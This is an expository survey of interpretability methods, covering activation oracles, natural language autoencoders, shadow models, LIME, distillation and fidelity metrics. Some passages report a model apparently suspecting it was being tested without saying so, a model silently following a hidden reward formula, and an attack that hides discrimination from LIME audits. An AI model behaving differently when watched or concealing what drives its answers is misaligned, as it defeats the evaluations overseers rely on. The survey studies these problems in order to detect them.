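A researcher can insert an activation into a language model's prompt, in place of a word's vector, and ask about it instead of labelling features one at a time. Two methods from 2024, Patchscopes and SelfIE, did this without training. LatentQA, from the same year, trained the model on activations paired with questions and answers, with the answers drawn from the text that produced the activations. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an assistant for a logical paradox about quantum mechanics. The trained model receives activations from the conversation and has to describe how the assistant engages the user. In December 2025 Adam Karvonen and colleagues named such models "activation oracles" and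 found that they answer better if they first learn to reconstruct the surrounding text from activations.

The training answers are mostly facts about the text, so an oracle may learn to recover the text and then reason from it. Millicent Li, Alberto Mario Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* by giving a model the original prompt and the question but no activations. The questions asked for facts such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. Across six kinds of fact, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 64% accuracy both with the prompt alone and with LatentQA training and activations, compared with 38% using Patchscopes. With Ministral 8B, the prompt alone did better than either method. Good results on these questions are therefore no evidence that a method reveals anything beyond the prompt.

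They also tested cases where the target model and the model describing it had learned different facts. They trained a target model on biographies of invented people with invented countries, foods and games, then tried to read these facts from its activations with LatentQA and Patchscopes. Both methods scored zero on all six attributes, although the target had learned the facts. In another test, the describing model had learned the facts and the target had not. LatentQA gave the correct answer 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the attribute. Each attribute had at most ten possible answers, so some of these may have been lucky guesses, but the target could not have supplied the facts. The describing model had apparently identified the names and answered with facts from its own training.

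Millicent Li and colleagues used models of about 8 billion parameters and did not test the newer activation oracles. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained some of their own oracles and found other problems. Rewording a question could shift the scores by 10%. One oracle, asked about a model's answer to a request for help bypassing electronic locks, made up an explanation about memorable brand names.

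### Models trained to explain themselves

If the describing model's own knowledge gets in the way, one option is to use a copy of the model being explained. Belinda Li, Zifan Carl Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, first released in November 2025, asked whether such a copy gives better explanations than another model would. They trained explainers to answer three kinds of question, with the answers supplied by existing methods:

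- What kind of input activates this feature? The answer was an existing label.
- If certain activations change, does the output change, and to what? For instance, the model completes "Paris is the capital of" with activations patched in from "Rome is the capital of".
- If part of the input disappears, does the answer change, and to what? The missing part was a hint such as "Hint: A" after a multiple-choice question.

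| Question | Model explained | Trained copy of that model | Another trained model | No explanation training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature labels (similarity to the existing label, out of 100) | Llama-3.1-8B | 76.2 | 70.3 (Qwen3-8B) | 40.1 |
| Result of patching (exactly right) | Qwen3-8B | 64.0% | 54.1% (Llama-3.1-8B) | 5.0% |
| Result of removing a hint (exactly right) | Qwen3-8B | 83.4% | 58.1% (Llama-3.1-8B) | 8.9% |

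A more capable model was still worse than the 8B model at explaining the 8B model's features. Llama-3.1-70B, which is almost nine times as large, scored only 63.9 on the feature labels. Belinda Li and colleagues conclude that models have "privileged access" to their own workings.

For feature labels, much of the advantage seems to come from having activations in a compatible format. Close relatives of the 8B model, such as Llama-3-8B, did just as well as its own copy, and first training a translation between the 70B model's activations and the 8B model's raised the larger model's score to 74.1. The result for hints is harder to explain this way, because the explainer can answer from the text alone. But a copy of a model tends to answer questions as the original does, so it may predict the original's answers well without representing how the original reached them.

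The quality of the training answers limits this approach too. Belinda Li and colleagues examined 100 of the explainer's labels that had received the lowest possible score. They attributed only about 27% to real mistakes by the explainer and 43.5% to poor existing labels. Training can average out random errors in the existing labels, but it will reproduce systematic ones. It can also teach a model to give false reasons, so a trained explainer's answers are not enough on their own. For the questions about patching and hints, anyone can check a prediction by running the experiment.

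### From activation to text and back

All the trained methods so far need correct answers for training, which researchers rarely have for the things they most want to know. The natural language autoencoders, or NLAs, that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues developed at Anthropic avoid this by testing whether a description contains enough information to rebuild the activation. One pass works as follows:

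1. The target model reads a text, and the researchers record its activation vector h at one layer and token.
2. A "verbaliser", which starts as a copy of the target, receives h in place of a word in a fixed prompt. It writes a description z of a few short paragraphs.
3. A "reconstructor", a copy of the target's layers up to the one that produced h, reads only z and outputs a vector ĥ.
4. Training adjusts both models to reduce the error:

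   loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, and the verbaliser learns by reinforcement. For the open models, the verbaliser writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes those with the smallest reconstruction errors more likely.

This loss does not require readable text, and in some early runs the descriptions became garbled even as reconstruction improved. The researchers therefore first train both models on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which reads each text and suggests what a language model would be "thinking about" at that point. A penalty then keeps the verbaliser close to this style. The reconstructions capture about 30% to 40% of the variation in the activations after the training on summaries, and 60% to 80% after the full training. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French lowers this figure only slightly,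 so the two models apparently do not rely on a code hidden in the wording.

The descriptions have led to some discoveries. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The NLA's descriptions referred to the user as a Russian speaker well before the answer began, and even before the prompt mentioned vodka. This led the researchers to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the responses.

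Editing a description can also change what the model does. Opus 4.6 was about to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the NLA's description mentioned "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit and its carrots in the description to a mouse and cheese, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two vectors to the model's activation. About half the time, the model then wrote a line that rhymed on the mouse theme. Replacing the whole activation with its reconstruction had no effect, so either the description had captured only part of the plan or the plan was partly stored elsewhere.

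The descriptions also contain many false statements. For a passage about Korean historical records, the NLA named a source that did not appear in the passage. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about general themes were true more often than claims about specific details, and that claims repeated at several nearby tokens were more reliable. They recommend reading the descriptions for themes and testing any resulting hypothesis with another method. Describing each activation also takes about 500 tokens of text, so covering every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens is impractical.

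### Identifying an activation without explaining it

In October 2026 Šekrst and Geld argued that successfully reconstructing an activation from a description does not show that the description explains what the activation does. Suppose a description states that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The part about the words may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right vector. The claim about softening bad news could then be true, false or missing without affecting the score. If it does affect the score, that is because its wording moves the reconstructed vector closer to or further from the target, whether or not the claim is true.

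Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had partly tested this by deleting claims from descriptions. Deleting true claims harmed reconstruction more than deleting false ones, and deleting false claims related to the text harmed it more than deleting unrelated ones. Šekrst and Geld reply that the same order would be expected if the reconstructor rewards closeness to the topic, since true claims are usually closest. The test also covered no claims about the model's reasoning, only claims about the input text, which anyone can check by reading it.

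They are right about the score, and the developers never treated it as proof. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that the verbaliser could make inferences that go beyond the activation, and they supported their case studies with other evidence. But *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) points out that reconstruction is still the main criterion NLA users apply.

The edited descriptions provide better evidence than the score does. In one experiment, a user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number while the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's description and added the resulting difference to the model's activation, the model gave odd numbers more often. The edit added no mention of odd numbers, so it had not simply planted the answer.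 Šekrst and Geld accept that the activation influences the choice, but object that it could represent the instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs instead of a belief about rewards. This distinction matters for claims about what the model believed, but hardly matters for whether the reward formula affected the answer. The experiment is also fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

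The objection is stronger where no direct check exists. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an NLA to find out whether Opus 4.6 suspected that it was being tested. In 10 of 16 evaluations, the descriptions indicated this suspicion in more than 5% of transcripts, and in seven of those ten the model never expressed it in its output. The share of such transcripts rose when the researchers steered the model to treat its situation as a test, and fell or stayed the same when they made the prompts more realistic. Šekrst and Geld point out that an activation representing artificial-sounding prompts would behave the same way. The experiments show that the NLA detects something related to being tested, but not that "suspicion" is the right word for it.

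Šekrst and Geld suggest reporting claims about what an activation does separately from claims that only identify it, and marking the first kind as hypotheses until they pass an intervention test. They also suggest reporting how often the checkable claims are false, as a minimum estimate of the rate for the others. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) instead change the training so that the reconstructor models the whole range of activations that would fit a description, rather than a single best guess. On three families of open models, this kept the descriptions as informative as ordinary NLA training does, while slowing the growth of false claims and bad writing. The new training still rewards descriptions for matching activations, so Šekrst and Geld's objection would apply to it.

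### Whether the text adds anything to the prompt

An NLA might also only restate the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that a language model given the full text would probably do well on all five tests they used to track progress during training. They argue that an NLA is less likely than a follow-up question to produce new inferences, because it receives one activation rather than the whole conversation. But in the Korean example, the verbaliser received only one activation and still added a plausible source of its own.

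*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) addresses the issue more directly, though not as a reply to Šekrst and Geld. Mossing also worked on the original NLAs. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age group, the period of a book, or the native language of a student writing in English. For almost all of 32 ways of asking, Qwen did better when it read NLA descriptions of its own activations than when it read the document. The descriptions evidently contained information that Qwen could not report from the text. The text may have contained it too, because Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the documents alone. An NLA may therefore be most useful for finding what a model has picked up but cannot or will not state, and less useful when a stronger model can read the same prompt.

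Their experiments also support the objection to using reconstruction as a measure. Scores on all their tests improved during the first 100 rounds of reinforcement learning. The descriptions then became worse at revealing the period of a book and the methods Qwen might have used for mathematics problems, even though reconstruction kept improving. Rewarding true statements and penalising false ones for a short final phase made the checkable claims considerably more accurate, but doing so throughout training made the descriptions vague.

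The hardest test was whether a description can show why a model gave an answer. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen questions with a misleading mark next to a wrong option, then tried to tell from the NLA's text whether the mark had caused Qwen's mistake. Neither longer training nor their improvements to the method helped. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may hold little information about what a model would have done with a different prompt. They cite a 2026 study by Karvonen and colleagues, in which several methods that read activations, including NLAs, were no better than reading the transcript alone at predicting whether edits to a prompt would change a model's behaviour.

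## Training a shadow model to imitate the original

Researchers need access to the inside of a network to derive a mechanism from its weights, patch its activations or describe those activations in words. A shadow model requires only the network's answers, so an outsider can build one even for a company's secret credit-scoring system. The drawback is that agreement between the two models is the only evidence for the explanation.

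Building and checking a shadow model takes four steps:

1. Choose a set of inputs, either by taking real data or by generating new cases.
2. Run the original on each input and record its answer, right or wrong.
3. Train a readable model, such as a decision tree, a list of rules or a weighted sum, on the inputs and the recorded answers.
4. Run both models on new inputs and count how often they agree.

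Rules can express things that a heatmap cannot. *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (Houben, Abrecht and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a classifier that decides a person in a picture is asleep. A heatmap can only mark the eyes, whereas a rule can state that they are closed. But the rule needs "eyes closed" as an input, and an image classifier receives only pixels. Shadow models are therefore easiest to use on tables whose columns already mean something, such as medical records or loan applications.

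### Growing a decision tree from a network's answers

Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (1996) introduced TREPAN, the classic version of this method. TREPAN imitates a network with a decision tree, which classifies each input through a series of tests.

An ordinary tree-building program has a fixed set of examples. Each question divides them into smaller groups, so the questions near the bottom of the tree are based on very few. TREPAN avoids this shortage by generating more examples. To choose a question for patients over 60 with high blood pressure, for instance, it generates such patients, has the network classify them, and picks the question that best separates the network's classes. It uses at least 1,000 cases, real and generated, for each question.

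TREPAN extends the tree wherever this would help most, using the formula

priority = reach × (1 − fidelity)

Reach is the share of all inputs that arrive at a given point in the tree, and fidelity is the share of those on which the tree agrees with the network. A point that receives 30% of the inputs, and where the tree matches the network on 90% of them, has a priority of 0.03 (0.3 × 0.1). A point that receives 10% and matches on 60% has a priority of 0.04 (0.1 × 0.4), so TREPAN works on the second point first. Craven and Shavlik limited their trees to 15 questions to keep them readable.

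TREPAN generates a case by drawing each feature separately, according to how common its values are in the training data. This can produce combinations that never occur in reality, such as a ten-year-old with a pension. Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, preserved more of the connections between features by fitting a mixture of bell curves to the training data and drawing cases from that. They proved that as the number of cases grows, their tree approaches the one that the same step-by-step procedure would build with unlimited cases. This guarantees that the tree is stable, but a tree of limited size may still imitate the original poorly.

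The trees were only moderately stable. Bastani and colleagues extracted ten of them from a single model of diabetes risk. With 2,000 generated cases per question, two trees had the same question in the same place 52% of the time on average. With 20,000 cases, the figure rose to 67%, so about a third of what a reader would have learned about the model still depended on chance. An older method reached only 22% with the smaller sample and 25% with the larger one.

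### Imitation without the training data

To generate realistic cases, both methods use the original model's training data, which an outsider may not have. In *Interpretability of Blackbox ML Models through Dataview Extraction and Shadow Model creation*, Patir, Singhal and colleagues (2020) tried to recover a substitute for this data from the model itself. They start with a random record and ask the model to classify it. If the model is at least 70% confident that the record belongs to the desired class, they keep it. Otherwise they change some of its features at random and try again, changing fewer features after each failure. They call the records they keep the model's "data view" and train a decision tree on them as the shadow model.

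The random search works well only when there are few features. In a test on shopping records with two classes, the tree agreed with the original 100% of the time with 10 features, 85% with 20, 68% with 50 and 52% with 75. Random guessing would give 50% if the classes were the same size. Training a second network to generate the records kept agreement at about 72% with 75 features, but this approach did much worse with many classes.

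Patir and colleagues leave out low-confidence records so that a simpler tree can match the original model on the rest. The tree therefore gets no training on borderline cases, such as a loan application that narrowly failed, even though the applicant would want an explanation.

They took their method of generating records from a 2017 paper by Reza Shokri and colleagues, which uses "shadow model" in a different sense. Shokri's team wanted to determine whether a particular record was in a model's training data, which could reveal, for example, that someone had been a patient at a certain hospital. They built several imitations of the model using their own data, so they knew which records each one was trained on. They then trained a classifier to infer from an imitation's outputs whether a record was in its training data, and applied this classifier to the original model. These shadow models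 don't have to be readable, and nobody uses them as explanations.

### What a fidelity score is worth

Fidelity is the share of test inputs on which the shadow model gives the same answer as the original. If a shadow model gives the same answer as a bank's model on 184 of 200 new loan applications, its fidelity is 184/200 = 92%.

Some of these matches may be luck. Suppose each model says yes to 80% of applicants. If their answers had nothing to do with each other, both would say yes 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time and both would say no 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time, so they would still agree on 68%. A common correction, called Cohen's kappa, measures how much of the remaining distance the shadow model has covered:

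corrected fidelity = (0.92 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.24 / 0.32 = 0.75

A score of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The correction matters most when one answer is rare. For Diederich's classifier of emotional tone, a rule that always answered "no" would have had a fidelity of about 93% and a corrected score of 0.

Two models can also agree because both are good at the task. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) imagine three independently trained models that are right 55%, 75% and 95% of the time. The weakest can agree with the best on at most 60% of cases, while the middle one must agree with the best on at least 70%. The middle model would therefore look like a better imitation of the best one, although neither imitates it.

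This affects how to read TREPAN's results. Craven and Shavlik report the accuracy of each network and tree along with the fidelity. The last column shows roughly how often the tree and the network would agree if their mistakes were unrelated, calculated from the two accuracies.

| Task | Network's accuracy | Tree's accuracy | Fidelity | Agreement if mistakes were unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
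| Diagnosing heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 72% |
| Recognising promoters (stretches of DNA that switch genes on) | 90.6% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 81% |
| Recognising protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 87% |
| Predicting a politician's party from votes | 92.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 84% |

The heart-disease tree clearly copied its network, including its mistakes. The promoter tree has a fidelity of 85.7%, only five points more than two models with the same accuracy but unrelated errors would reach. Even that gap overstates how well the tree imitates the network, because independently trained models tend to fail on the same hard cases. The promoter tree may therefore reflect patterns in the DNA more than the workings of the network.

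Stanton and colleagues propose a better control, which is to train a second shadow model in the same way but to imitate a different original that does the same task. If the second shadow model agrees with the first original about as often as the first shadow model does, the agreement comes from skill at the task and not from imitation.

### Imitating one decision at a time

A small tree can imitate a small network, but *Evolutionary Approaches to Explainable Machine Learning* (Zhou and Hu, 2023) points out that a shadow model of a large network will be either a poor approximation or too big to read. One way around this is to imitate the original only near a single input. The best-known method of this kind is LIME, introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016). To explain how a classifier labelled a piece of text, LIME makes many copies of the text with random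 words missing, gets the classifier's output for each copy, and fits a weighted sum that predicts these outputs from the words that remain. Each word's weight is its contribution to the decision.

Formally, LIME looks for the readable model g that minimises

L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

where f is the original, x is the input and Ω(g) measures how complicated g is. For text, LIME allows g to use at most K words. The first term measures how badly g imitates f near x:

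L(f, g, πₓ) = sum over all copies z of πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

Here z′ lists which words are present in the copy z, and D is the distance between the copy and the original text. The weight πₓ is 1 for an exact copy and shrinks towards zero as more words go missing, so LIME gives priority to matching the classifier on texts similar to x. The setting σ determines how close a copy must be to count as similar.

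In one demonstration, a classifier separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on new examples. LIME showed a problem that the accuracy score did not reveal, which was that the classifier relied on words from the post headers, such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

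A weighted sum cannot represent words that change each other's meaning, however. Suppose a classifier gives the film review "not bad" a 0.8 probability of being positive. It gives "not" alone 0.4, "bad" alone 0.1 and an empty text 0.5. If all four versions count equally, the best-fitting sum is

0.3 + 0.3 × (1 if "not" is present) + 0 × (1 if "bad" is present)

This sum gives "bad" no influence, although deleting the word from the review halves the probability. "Bad" raises the probability by 0.4 next to "not" and lowers it by 0.4 otherwise, so the two effects cancel. Giving more weight to nearby versions reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful weighted sum if the original behaves in a complicated way even close to x. They suggest measuring how well g matches f on the altered copies and showing users the result.

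They also describe LIME as fairly robust to the random choice of copies. Warnecke, Arp and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security*, found otherwise when they applied it to four neural networks that look for malicious or vulnerable software. When they explained the same decision several times, fewer than half of the most important features were the same from one run to the next on three of the networks, and only 4% were on the fourth. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) also argues that users should not overlook the uncertainty in LIME's fitting process.

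LIME sometimes failed to explain the model's answer for a harmless Android app because the sum it fitted was empty. Deleting features from a harmless app hardly ever makes it look malicious, so nearly all the altered copies get the same answer as the original. At least one altered copy in twenty got the opposite answer for only 31% of harmless apps.

Tan, Hooker and colleagues (2018), in *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models*, studied shadow models that cover all inputs but are still sums, with one curve for each feature:

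G(x) = h₀ + h₁(x₁) + h₂(x₂) + … + hₚ(xₚ)

Training chooses the curves that minimise the average squared difference between G and the original. These shadow models generally imitated the original more accurately than other explanations that add up separate effects, as expected, since training optimises for this. But when features interact, there is no single correct sum. For example, a bank might approve a loan only if the applicant has both a high income and high savings. If 90% of applicants have high savings, regardless of income, a high income raises the chance of approval by 90 percentage points on average. If only 10% have high savings, it raises the chance by 10 points. The curve for income is therefore nine times as steep in the first case, even though the bank's rule is the same in both.

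### Cheap language models in place of expensive ones

Methods like LIME need so many queries that using them on large language models can be expensive. In *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) calculate that explaining GPT-4o's answers to 50 inputs, with 1,000 altered copies of each, would take 50,000 queries and cost more than $100. They therefore run LIME on a small, cheap model and use the result to explain the expensive one. They don't train the small model to imitate the large one, but rely on the observation that language models tend to behave alike. The approach therefore requires checking that the two models are similar enough.

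The check has two stages. The first happens once per task. For a sample of inputs on which the two models agree, Liu and colleagues produce one explanation from the cheap model and one from the expensive model. They measure how well each explanation predicts the expensive model's answers to altered copies of the input, and calculate

d = (score of the cheap model's explanation) − 0.9 × (score of the expensive model's own explanation)

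The researchers keep sampling, up to 50 inputs, until a statistical test shows with 95% confidence whether the average d is above zero. If it is, the cheap model passes. In the second stage, they compare the two models' answers on every input. If the answers match, they use the cheap model's explanation. Otherwise, they pay for one from the expensive model.

For GPT-4o, this reduced the cost by 90.5% on average. The saving was smaller on multiple-choice exam questions, where the best cheap model cut the cost to about a fifth. When the first stage approved a cheap model, the approval was correct 98.9% of the time.

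Liu and colleagues report "over 90% fidelity", but this is relative to the expensive model's own explanations, which are imperfect. On long film reviews, LIME explanations made from GPT-4o's answers correctly predicted its response to altered reviews 78.4% of the time. Explanations from Qwen2.5-7B correctly predicted GPT-4o's response 70.9% of the time, which is just over 90% of 78.4% but still wrong for nearly three in ten altered reviews. On short film reviews, the figures were 91.7% and 89.6%.

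An imperfect match between the two models can still be good enough for some purposes. Liu and colleagues added misleading examples to GPT-4o's prompt until its accuracy at judging short reviews fell below 80%. They then removed every example that the cheap model's explanations marked as harmful, and accuracy rose to 94.0%. Using GPT-4o's own explanations gave 94.2%, and removing examples at random gave 87.1%. The task only required knowing which examples lowered accuracy, not how GPT-4o processed them. Liu and colleagues expect the two models to match less well on problems that need difficult reasoning.

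### Whether a matching shadow works like the original

A shadow model can closely approximate the original without computing its outputs the same way, although Bastani and colleagues argue that a tree that approximates a model well enough "mirrors the computation performed by the complex model". In an invented example, a bank's model approves everyone whose income is above the median and uses no other information. A shadow model approves everyone who lives in the richer half of the city's postcodes. Since people with high incomes mostly live in those postcodes, the two models agree on 95% of applicants. Testing on more applicants from the same city would still show about 95% agreement.

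Now suppose the researcher gives every applicant a random postcode. The original's answers stay the same, but the shadow model's answers are no longer related to income. Each model approves half the applicants, so they agree 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 50% of the time, the rate expected by chance.

The choice of queries therefore determines whether fidelity can reveal the difference. Drawing each feature separately, as TREPAN does, breaks the link between income and postcode, so a tree trained on such queries would have to use income. Realistic queries preserve the link, so the wrong explanation can still have high fidelity. But with unrealistic queries, a small tree may use up its few splits on cases the original will never be given.

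Another approach is to compare how the two models reach their answers. DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, calls this "internal fidelity". One way to measure it is to apply the same explanation method to both models and count how many of the most important features they share. Another is to compare the changes that would reverse each model's decision. In the bank example, a rejected applicant would need a higher income to be accepted by the original but a new address to be accepted by the shadow model, so the two would fail this test despite their 95% agreement.

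Warnecke and colleagues tested how many important features two of their security networks shared with copies trained to imitate them. They treated each network as a black box and used its recorded answers to train three copies, with one, two and three hidden layers. They then applied layer-wise relevance propagation, a heatmap method that needs the weights, to the original and the copies, and compared the ten most important features for each decision. For a network that detects Android malware, a copy and the original shared about 70% of these features on average, while the copies shared about 85% with one another. For a network that detects malicious PDF files, the overlap was about 55%.

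The copies thus resembled one another more than they resembled the original, even though they had different numbers of layers. Several shadow models could therefore agree on an explanation that is wrong for the original. Warnecke and colleagues nevertheless consider copying a good alternative to LIME and similar methods when the weights are unavailable. Both figures also concern which inputs matter, so even a perfect overlap wouldn't show that two networks process those inputs in the same way.

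### Teachers and students

Engineers also train imitations because a small "student" model costs less to run than the large "teacher" it copies, a practice called distillation. The student usually learns from the teacher's probabilities and not just its final answers, because "70% cat, 25% fox, 5% car" contains more information than "cat". Distillation shows how closely one network can imitate another when the imitation doesn't have to be readable.

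Stanton and colleagues gave the student the same design as its teacher, so a perfect match was possible in principle. With a small network that recognises handwritten digits, the two agreed on more than 99% of new images. With a larger network that sorts photographs into 100 categories, agreement was much lower, even after the researchers added artificially generated images. Making students bigger hardly helped. One major cause was that training failed to make the student match the teacher even on the training images. Some students were more accurate than their teachers, which is only possible if the imitation is imperfect. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) also found that fidelity never reached 100%, although students that matched their teachers more closely tended to benefit more from distillation. If a network with the same design as its teacher can't copy it exactly, a tree with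 15 questions is unlikely to do so on a comparable task.

Other researchers have looked inside both models, usually GPT-2 small, in which Wang and colleagues found the indirect-object circuit, and DistilGPT-2, a student with six layers instead of twelve. In *Distilled Circuits*, Haskins and Adams (2025) compared the circuits that the two use to continue a series of numbers. Removing the circuit made each model prefer a wrong number. But the student had merged some of the teacher's components and dropped others, including an attention head that detects related items earlier in the text. It also depended more heavily on fewer components, so damage to one of them could do more harm. Haskins and Adams found similar changes in two other pairs, including a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and a student half that size.

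*What Survives Distillation?* (Faumi and Sumanathilaka, October 2026) compared the same pair on two tasks. On indirect-object sentences, GPT-2 chose the right name 94.8% of the time and DistilGPT-2 only 35.2%, which is worse than guessing. The student tends to pick the repeated name, which the teacher's circuit rules out. Yet its text is fluent, and it scores only somewhat worse than the teacher on a general measure of text prediction. On the second task, completing a range of years with a later year, the student was right 87.3% of the time and the teacher 94.0%. A head in the student's layer 4 had almost the same attention pattern as the head in the teacher's layer 9 that compares the years, with a correlation of 0.945.

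Faumi and Sumanathilaka conclude that distillation destroys some circuits and moves others. The first result is more a warning about averages than about hidden mechanisms, because measuring fidelity on indirect-object sentences would have revealed the failure. The second result may not show that imitation can reproduce a mechanism, because the student, DistilGPT-2, may have kept a head it started with. It began training with a copy of every other layer of GPT-2, and the matching heads have the same number within their layers. A shadow model that learns from answers alone starts without copied layers, so these comparisons probably overstate how much of a mechanism imitation can recover.

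With access to both models, researchers can also measure internal fidelity more directly. Haskins and Adams score the similarity of matching components, giving more weight to those with more influence on the output. *Circuit Distillation* (2025) compares a 1-billion-parameter student with an 8-billion-parameter teacher on tracking objects in a text. It compares the activations of matched attention heads, with unmatched heads as a control, and checks whether patching ranks the heads in the same order of importance in both models. The patching comparison is more informative because matching activations could be a coincidence. But someone who built a shadow model because the original was closed can't run either test or use replacement models.

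### Accusing and clearing a model by mistake

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, is the best-known critic of using shadow models as explanations. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she argues that a shadow model must be wrong somewhere, because one that matched the original perfectly would make the original unnecessary. She adds that if a shadow model agrees with the original 90% of the time, a tenth of its explanations are wrong, so nobody can trust any of them.

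This part of Rudin's argument is overstated, because it is easy to check whether the two models agree on a particular case. Liu and colleagues check every input and discard the shadow model's explanation when the answers differ. Rudin argues more convincingly that even a shadow model that agrees almost perfectly with the original may use completely different features. Comparing the models' answers on ordinary cases will not reveal this.

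Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary system that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica built a simple model of COMPAS's scores that included race, found that race mattered, and accused COMPAS of depending on it. Rudin replies that age and criminal history are correlated with race, and that COMPAS may use them in a way ProPublica's model couldn't represent. A simple model would then attribute some of their effect to race. ProPublica's model was therefore weak evidence about what COMPAS computes. COMPAS could still be unfair, since a system can treat groups unequally without using race as an input. Rudin suggests calling the results of such models "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

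Conversely, a shadow model can make a discriminatory model look fair. Suppose a bank's model handles 1,000 applications, 100 of them from a minority group, and rejects 40 qualified members of that group because they belong to it. A shadow model that copies everything except this rule looks fair and agrees with the original on 960 applications, so its fidelity is 96%. All the evidence of discrimination is in the other 4%, which a reader would probably dismiss as noise. Measuring fidelity separately for each group would expose the problem, since it would be 60% for the minority and 100% for everyone else.

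A company could also hide discrimination deliberately. The Tan and Warnecke papers both discuss a 2020 attack by Dylan Slack and colleagues on LIME and SHAP, a related method that weights the altered copies differently. The altered copies often look unlike real data, so a model can learn to recognise them. It then discriminates against real applicants but applies a harmless rule to the altered copies, and the explanation describes only that rule. Measuring fidelity on the altered copies, as Ribeiro and colleagues suggest, would not catch this, because the explanation matches the model's answers there. Warnecke and colleagues note that the attack is hard to carry out, since someone has to divert the altered copies before the ordinary model classifies them, but this is less of an obstacle for a company that controls the whole system.

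### When only the answers are available

Rudin recommends using a model that people can read in the first place. She reports that three simple rules about age and past crimes predict rearrest as accurately as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 pieces of information. Where such a model exists, building a shadow model of something more complicated makes little sense. But only the organisation that chooses the model can follow this advice. An auditor, a journalist or a rejected applicant has to deal with the model already in use. The advice also doesn't help with large language models, since nobody has a short list of rules that can replace one.

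Warnecke and colleagues make the same distinction and recommend methods that use the weights to anyone who has them, since these did better on nearly every criterion they tested. But if a remote company trained the model, or an auditor is examining a proprietary product, methods that need only queries may be all that is available. Outsiders who evaluate commercial AI systems are usually in this position.

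The defence is strongest when the researcher treats the shadow model as a source of hypotheses and tests them on the original. A researcher who suspects that the bank uses postcodes can submit the same application with several different postcodes. The decision won't change, so a few dozen queries are enough to refute an explanation that has 95% fidelity. Changing the income will reverse the decision at the median, whatever the postcode. These tests are also interventions, but only on the inputs, so they can show that the bank's model uses income but not how. Complete, realistic applications also make it harder for a dishonest model to recognise the test.

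## Why no single score settles whether an explanation is right

The logical operation "exclusive or" is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. There are at least two ways to compute it:

(a or b) and not (a and b)

(a and not b) or (b and not a)

The table shows every possible input, with 1 for true and 0 for false.

| a | b | a or b | a and b | a and not b | b and not a | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
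| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two formulas give the same answer for all four combinations of inputs, so a shadow model that used one would have 100% fidelity to an original that used the other, and more queries wouldn't reveal a difference. The formulas differ only in their intermediate steps. When both inputs are 1, the steps of the formula that starts with "a or b" give 1 and 1, while the other formula's steps give 0 and 0.

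*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) puts the general problem in a formula. If o is everything an investigator can observe and z is the hidden mechanism, then

p(o, z) = p(o) · q(z | o)

where p(o) is how often each observation occurs and q is a theory of which mechanism lies behind it. Every q fits the observations equally well, so even perfect knowledge of p(o) can't show which one is true. To narrow the choice, the investigator needs either an assumption about the mechanism or a new kind of observation. Full access to a network provides new observations, such as the intermediate values in the table, but these may not be enough either.

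### Tens of thousands of explanations for one network

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) describes a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, trained to compute "exclusive or". The network was small enough to list every possible circuit in it. The researchers ran each circuit with the rest of the network removed and found 85 that always gave the right answer.

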